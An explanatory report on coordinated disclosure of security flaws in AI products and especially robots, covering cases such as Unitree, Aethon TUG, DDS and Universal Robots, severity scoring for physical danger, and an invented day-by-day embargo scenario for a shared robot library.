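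The model's supplier then has to decide which of its customers to warn. The CVE rules require notifying upstream maintainers but not warning everyone downstream. A company that offers its model online knows its customers, so it can first warn those whose products give the model access to private data or powerful tools. A publisher of open weights usually doesn't know who uses them, so a public notice may be its only option.

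Some weaknesses also appear in competing products. In July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents within ten days by exploiting the same flaw, according to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026). In September, The Information's *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot* reported a problem shared by coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* warned that the CoSnitch technique might affect other companies' models.

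In such cases, one supplier's fix can expose another supplier's users, because attackers can read the first advisory and try the same technique elsewhere. Before publishing, the finder should test similar products where the suppliers' rules allow it, and offer all the affected suppliers one disclosure date. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can help if the finder doesn't have contacts at each company. But the date should not depend on the slowest supplier, because a single company could then keep the users of every other product uninformed.

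## Flaws in robots, with one case worked day by day

Robot makers share code, as AI suppliers do, but they often find it harder to repair, and their mistakes can injure people. On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a public database of flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), the group judged that 81 of the 255 robot flaws (31.8%) could seriously affect physical safety. Attackers could exploit 167 of the 255 over a network without logging in or needing any action from a user.

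The group found evidence of a fix for only half of the robot flaws, compared with 90% of those in AI software. Some makers may have repaired flaws without announcing it, but robots also stay vulnerable for practical reasons. A factory robot can work for well over a decade, possibly longer than its maker wants to support the software. Installing an update means stopping the robot, and often the production line around it. If the update changes how the robot moves or stops, the owner may have to repeat safety tests before people can work near it again.

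Some robot flaws are much easier to fix than others. In July 2026 SharkNinja fixed a flaw that let someone with access to one Shark vacuum cleaner send commands to others. It made the change on its cloud service, so owners did not have to install anything. Spain's INCIBE knew of no fix for three flaws it described in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use. One of them let anyone on the robot's own Wi-Fi steer it without a password.

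### The ROS 2 disclosure policy

Many robot makers build on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a free collection of libraries and tools for robots. Open Robotics' *ROS 2 Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, known as REP 2006, covers a defined set of common packages in ROS 2, the system's second generation. Open Robotics also offers to help finders reach companies that sell ROS-based robots but have no way to receive reports.

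Open Robotics normally replies within two business days. After evaluating the flaw, it sends the finder a risk assessment and, where applicable, an expected date for the fix. It asks her not to discuss the flaw publicly until it has published a fix or at least 90 days have passed since her report, unless both sides agree otherwise. Its own staff follow the same timetable. If the flaw has widespread impact, Open Robotics may bring in a neutral coordinator, such as CERT/CC or the industrial-systems team that is now part of CISA.

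The 90 days give the ROS developers time to write a fix but give robot makers no time to adopt it. If the developers publish a fix on day 20, the finder can publish the details that same day, while every robot that contains the package is still vulnerable. A maker that depends on ROS 2 therefore needs to follow its releases closely.

The policy also has a safe harbour, but it does not cover tests on working robots done without the owner's or operator's consent, because a test that goes wrong could hurt someone. A finder can instead test her own robot with nobody in reach, or use a simulator.

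### DDS: one standard, six suppliers

By default, the parts of a ROS 2 robot exchange messages through the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a standard that several suppliers implement in their software products. In 2021 researchers from several companies found 13 flaws in six of these products. Alias Robotics, a robot-security company that took part, says the researchers spent months disclosing the flaws privately and worked with the authorities. CISA published its advisory, ICSA-21-315-02, on 11 November 2021 and updated it on 1 February 2022.

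The table is based on CISA's *Multiple Data Distribution Service (DDS) Implementations (Update A)* (2021). The worst flaws could let an attacker run programs on a device or stop it from working.

| Supplier and product | Identifiers | Highest score | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eclipse CycloneDDS | 2 | 6.6 | Version 0.8.0 |
| eProsima Fast DDS | 1 | 7.5 | Version 2.4.0 |
| GurumNetworks GurumDDS | 2 | 8.6 | None listed |
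| OCI OpenDDS | 3 | 8.6 | Version 3.18.1 |
| RTI Connext DDS | 4 | 7.5 | Patches and advice from the supplier |
| TwinOaks CoreDX DDS | 1 | 7.5 | Version 5.9.1, for users with a login |

GurumNetworks did not respond to CISA's requests to coordinate, so CISA published without its input and told users to contact the company. Trend Micro, whose researchers helped find the flaws, wrote that every supplier had patched or mitigated them. GurumNetworks may have done so without telling CISA, but CISA listed every version of GurumDDS as vulnerable, so customers had no patched version to look for.

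Four of the suppliers had the same weakness in their software, which let an attacker use it to flood another device with traffic. Each supplier received its own CVE identifier for the weakness. Under today's counting rules, separate identifiers would be correct only if suppliers can implement the standard safely.

### Aethon's hospital robots

Aethon's TUG robots carry medicines and supplies in hundreds of hospitals. Researchers at the security company Cynerio found five flaws in the system while working for one of these hospitals, according to SC Media. One researcher had noticed odd network traffic that seemed to come from the lift and door sensors. The flaws, which Cynerio named JekyllBot:5, could let a remote attacker control the robots.

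CISA's *Aethon TUG Home Base Server* lists five flaws: CVE-2022-1059, CVE-2022-1066, CVE-2022-1070, CVE-2022-26423 and CVE-2022-27494. CISA's industrial-systems team reserved CVE-2022-1070 on 24 March 2022 and made the flaw public on 12 April, according to MITRE's *CHANNEL ACCESSIBLE BY NON-ENDPOINT CWE-300* (2022). The embargo lasted at least 19 days, but the record doesn't include the date Cynerio first reported the flaw.

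The US health department's cybersecurity centre, HC3, warned hospitals the next day. Its *ICS Advisory* (2022) reported that the flaws affected every version of Aethon's server software before version 24 and that Aethon had a plan to deal with them. The software runs on the server that controls the robots, so hospitals could probably update it without servicing each robot.

### Unitree in 2025 and 2026

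The Chinese company Unitree makes humanoid and four-legged robots. On 14 May 2025, three researchers, Andreas Makris, Kevin Finisterre and Konstantin Severov, first contacted it about flaws that let anyone within Bluetooth range take full control of several models. On 20 July, Unitree indicated that a fix might take years. The researchers published the details on 20 September, 129 days after first contact. This timeline comes from *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) by AHA!, a group of security researchers that assigned one of the CVE identifiers.

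IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that the flaws affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. The finders said that a compromised robot could search for others nearby and take them over automatically. AHA! warned that attackers could use such robots to endanger operators and bystanders.

On 26 September, six days after the details came out, AHA! published the record for CVE-2025-35027, and MITRE published the records for CVE-2025-60017, CVE-2025-60250 and CVE-2025-60251. On 7 October, AHA! confirmed that Unitree's recent updates did not fix CVE-2025-35027.

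The finders had waited well beyond 90 days, and they had little reason to wait longer when the supplier talked of taking years. But publishing full details helped attackers while owners had no patch. A notice naming only the models and the danger would have let owners keep their robots away from strangers without revealing the attack method, though it would also have put less pressure on Unitree.

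Unitree responded better the next year, when Olivier Laflamme found two more ways to take over the G1 EDU, a version of its humanoid (CVE-2026-76639 and CVE-2026-76640). One of them again started over Bluetooth. Part of the problem was a Unitree cloud service that gave a robot's secret key to any account holder without checking who owned the robot. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, reports that Unitree corrected this within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports a payment of $6,700.

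The cloud repair had already broken the attack Laflamme demonstrated by the time he published on 27 August 2026. Unitree had issued no guidance confirming which firmware version fixed the robots themselves, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). Five days later, Unitree released new firmware that reportedly blocks the rest of the attack, but Laflamme has not checked it.

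### Universal Robots: the main case of 2026

The most important robot flaw of 2026 is arguably CVE-2026-8153, in robot arms that the Danish company Universal Robots makes to work alongside people, known as cobots. An attacker who could reach one of the controller's network services could run commands on the controller without logging in. Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8. It affects machines already working in factories around the world, though the Unitree flaws spread more dramatically.

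Vera Mens of the security company Claroty found the flaw, and Universal Robots coordinated its disclosure through CISA and VINCE. The CVE record appeared on Friday 8 May 2026, according to GCVE's *Command injection in Dashboard Server interface* (2026). Universal Robots published its advisory on Monday 11 May, recommending version 5.25.1 of its PolyScope 5 software, which fixes the flaw. CISA's advisory, ICSA-26-134-17, followed on Thursday 14 May. Neither advisory gives the date of the report, so outsiders can't tell how long the company took.

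Customers who could not update at once could switch off the vulnerable service if they did not use it, let only trusted computers connect to it, or put the robots behind a firewall and separate them from the office network. At the time of publication, nobody had reported attacks to CISA.

Universal Robots said that its robots are not meant to be reachable from the internet and that company firewalls usually prevent it. In SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking*, Mens answered that factory networks often have few internal barriers, so an intruder who gets in anywhere may be able to reach the robots. A firewall reduces the number of possible attackers but does little against someone who has already broken into an office computer. Mens said the least severe outcome would be control of a single cobot, which could endanger people, and the worst would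 be control of a whole fleet.

NVD's *CVE-2026-8153 Detail* at one point mistakenly listed only versions before 5.21.1 as vulnerable. An owner with version 5.22 would have concluded that the robot was safe, when it still needed the update to 5.25.1.

CISA made a similar mistake with two Eufy robot vacuums. Its first advisory, in September, told owners of both models to install version 1.6.4 or later. On 27 October it changed this to 1.4.6 or later for the Omni C20 and 3.1.36 or later for the X10 Pro, according to the Japanese report *ロボット掃除機「Eufy」2機種に欠陥 米CISAが修正版の番号を訂正* (日本時事新聞, 2026). For a month, the owner of an X10 Pro running version 2 or 3.0 would have had no reason to update. So it is worth checking a robot's version number against the maker's own advisory, and checking again later.

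### Do severity scores measure danger to people?

The basic CVSS formula has no term for injury. A flaw that lets strangers take over a Universal Robots arm scores 9.8, and one that let them take over an accounting server just as easily would score the same. The owner can learn from the score that the flaw is serious, but not that people should stay out of the arm's reach.

The Unitree flaws are a better example of CVSS understating danger. *CVE-2026-76640*, an entry from Croatia's computer emergency team, CERT.hr, gives the Bluetooth takeover 7.5, and CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-76639* gives the other flaw 8.8. Both flaws have the same impact score because either gives the attacker full control. The Bluetooth flaw scores lower overall because it is harder to exploit, although it is also the one that could spread from robot to robot.

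AHA! estimated a score of 7.3 for its 2025 flaw, assuming the flaw does no harm to availability. An attacker with full control could presumably switch the robot off, and counting that as serious harm would raise the score to 8.0. Neither score accounts for possible harm to people near the robot.

CVSS version 4.0 separates harm to the vulnerable system from harm to "subsequent" systems, which can include human safety, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*. SecurityWeek reported that it also adds a safety rating. CERT/CC's *Safety* defines the rating as "present" if the consequences could be at least marginal under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, and "negligible" otherwise.

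A supplier's safety rating is supplementary and does not change the score. Owners can adjust the score for danger in their own workplace, but they have to do so themselves. CISA's *Universal Robots Polyscope 5* (2026) records no harm to subsequent systems, even though the controller moves an arm. The flaw scores 9.3 under CVSS version 4.0. It would have scored 10 if the assessors had recorded serious harm to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of subsequent systems.

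Alias Robotics has proposed a separate Robot Vulnerability Scoring System that accounts for the robot's safety, the flaw's effects on downstream products, and the libraries involved. This would help an owner compare a flaw that reveals a map of the building with one that disables the same robot's collision detection. It would also give a library's maintainers a reason to treat a flaw as urgent because of where other companies use their code.

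Danger is hard to score because it depends on the workplace as much as the robot. An arm behind a fence is less dangerous than the same arm next to a worker, and the maker can't know which arrangement a customer has. Few owners would see a separate score anyway, because scanning tools and CVE records use CVSS. CERT/CC's *Safety Impact*, part of the SSVC system for setting priorities, may be more practical. It grades physical harm on a scale that goes up to multiple deaths, and the grade helps decide how quickly to act. Suppliers can also state the danger in words, such as "the arm may move while someone is within reach".

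### Who joins the embargo, and what ends it

A flaw in shared robot code involves many companies, and telling too few of them can be as harmful as telling too many. FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) gives the example of httpoxy, a flaw in how some web software handles requests. Someone discovered it in 2001 and others rediscovered it many times, but nobody investigated its effect on similar products until an exploit appeared in 2016. That wider investigation led to 14 CVE identifiers.

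FIRST recommends that suppliers know which outside components they use and set up contacts with upstream and downstream companies in advance. Suppliers of similar products may also need to know about a flaw, because one company's fix can reveal the same flaw in another's product. When several coordinators are involved, they should choose one to lead.

Makers of security tools and other defenders can join in time to have protection ready. Ordinary users normally learn of the flaw when it is published, although suppliers can give them advance notice without technical details. In 2016, for example, the OpenSSL encryption project announced five days ahead that it would release fixes for several serious flaws, so that users and downstream suppliers could make sure the right staff were available.

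FIRST sets no standard embargo length, as PortSwigger's *Best practice playbook expanded to include clear comms, safe harbor clauses* notes. It recommends a reasonable period unless there is clear evidence that the flaw is already public or that attackers are exploiting it. A rumour would not normally end an embargo, but a public description of the flaw would. Suppliers should then ask the finder how much has become public, put the repair first and publish an interim advisory with any workarounds. A group that shares private reports can expel members who leak them.

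### An invented case: the first week

Suppose a finder discovers a high-severity memory error in an open-source message library that eight robot makers use. Anyone on the same network could exploit it to take over a robot's main computer. She reports it on Monday 1 March 2027. The maintainers will release a patch on day 50, 20 April, and six makers will need another four weeks to adopt it. The other two, which make hospital delivery robots and factory arms, cannot update their fleets before June.

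The finder reports the flaw to the maintainers and to CISA on the same day, because the flaw affects many suppliers and some of the robots work in hospitals and factories. CISA agrees to lead the coordination. It spends the first week identifying the makers and contacts all eight on 8 March. The embargo then covers the finder, the library's maintainers, CISA and a small team at each maker. Everyone learns the finder's deadline at the start, so the two slow makers can immediately explain why they need until June.

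The maintainers are not a CNA, but they keep their code on GitHub, so they ask GitHub to assign a CVE identifier. GitHub reserves one, which all eight makers will use because their robots share the faulty code. If GitHub declined, the maintainers could ask VicOne, a security company whose scope as a CNA includes robots and middleware, or CISA as CNA of last resort.

The table shows what would have happened if finders with different policies had made the same report. The last row applies to finders with a plain 90-day deadline, like the one in Alias Robotics' *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*.

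| Date in 2027 | Day | What each policy would publish | State of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | 30 | Anthropic: details, unless it has allowed more time | No patch |
| 14 April | 44 | Anthropic, with its usual extension: details | No patch |
| 15 April | 45 | CERT/CC: a public note, unless it agrees to a later date | No patch |
| 20 April | 50 | ROS 2 policy: the finder may publish details | Library patched |
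| 30 April | 60 | Project Zero: details | Makers still testing |
| 20 May | 80 | Anthropic, if it agreed to wait for the patch: details | Six makers have updates |
| 30 May | 90 | Plain 90-day deadline: details | Two fleets still vulnerable |

The ROS 2 row would apply only if REP 2006 covered the library. If Project Zero is still running its Reporting Transparency trial, it might also publish a short notice around 8 March with the library's name and the deadline.

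### 31 March: day 30

The maintainers now have a draft patch but have not finished testing it. If Anthropic is the finder, the usual 14-day extension would take them only to 14 April, six days before the patch is due. They need a longer timetable, which Anthropic allows for software that is hard to update. This library may not qualify, because it is easy to update even though the robots are not. The maintainers should ask for the longer timetable early in March and include the robot makers' estimates.

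If Anthropic refuses and publishes, the embargo ends for everyone. GitHub publishes the CVE record with no fixed version available, and CISA and the makers release interim advisories the same day. Owners can put the robots on a separate network and block connections to the library from other computers. Where they can't do that, they may have to stop using the robots near people. A hospital could ask porters to carry medicines for a few weeks, but a factory might have to stop a production line.

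If Anthropic or another finder agrees to wait, then on 31 March owners still know nothing about the flaw and can only follow general advice, such as keeping robots off the internet and the office network. The makers can use this time to find out which models and versions contain the library, since they will have to list them later.

A leak would change these plans. Suppose someone at one of the makers posts a description of the flaw on a public forum on 25 March. The makers should then warn their customers at once, even though they have no patch. If attacks begin, makers that sell in the European Union also have to meet the EU's 24-hour reporting deadline.

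### 15 April: day 45

If the finder had taken the case to CERT/CC on 1 March, CERT/CC would normally publish now. With a patch due in five days, the maintainers would have a strong case for a short delay, and CERT/CC is willing to negotiate. Its *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists a supplier not being ready when an embargo ends as a problem for both sides, so the request would not be unusual.

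CISA has no reason to use its 45-day rule while the maintainers and makers are cooperating. If one of the eight makers had ignored CISA since 8 March, CISA could publish from 22 April. The patch would have been out for two days by then, so CISA could name that maker without revealing an unpatched flaw in the library.

The maintainers now do what OpenSSL did and announce a security release for 20 April. The notice names the library and the worst possible effect but not the type of flaw. Robot owners can arrange for staff to be available and decide which machines they could disconnect. Meanwhile, the makers test the draft patch privately, which should shorten their work after the release.

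### 20 April: day 50

The maintainers publish the patch and an advisory, and GitHub publishes the CVE record. CISA releases an advisory that lists the affected robots from all eight makers under that CVE identifier, with the workarounds for each. The makers also publish their own advisories. The two makers whose updates will not arrive before June should say so plainly, since their customers need to plan for more than a month of extra protection.

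This date matters more than either later deadline because attackers can now work out the flaw from the patch, even if the finder publishes nothing. The two makers that need until June are at greater risk than they were the day before.

The maintainers could avoid this by holding the patch back until June, but releasing it on time is better as long as owners of the slow makers' robots can isolate them. The library may have many other users who could install the patch at once, and waiting for two companies would leave them vulnerable for another six weeks. Ten organisations would also have to keep the flaw secret for more than three months.

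### 30 April: day 60

Project Zero would publish the full details ten days after the patch. The six faster makers are still testing their updates, which they expect to release by 18 May. Full details would save attackers some effort, but the makers could also use them to check their fixes.

Customers of all eight makers need to keep using the workarounds. CISA, which has been involved since the first day, can update its advisory as each maker releases a fix. The six makers should give exact version numbers for every model and ask CISA to check them, because one wrong number could lead owners to believe a vulnerable robot is safe.

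### 30 May: day 90

The longest of the four deadlines falls on a Sunday, and the next day is a US public holiday. The finder could reasonably wait until Tuesday 1 June so that security staff are at work when the details come out.

Six makers have released their updates, though some of their customers will not have installed them. Even 90 days was not enough for the other two makers, whose fleets remain vulnerable. The finder has no good reason to give the six makers' customers less information because of that delay, but she can describe the flaw and leave out a working exploit until the last two makers have finished.

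In June, the hospital robot maker can update a few machines at a time while the others keep working. The factory arms need a planned stop and new safety tests, so their owners should keep each arm isolated until it has passed.
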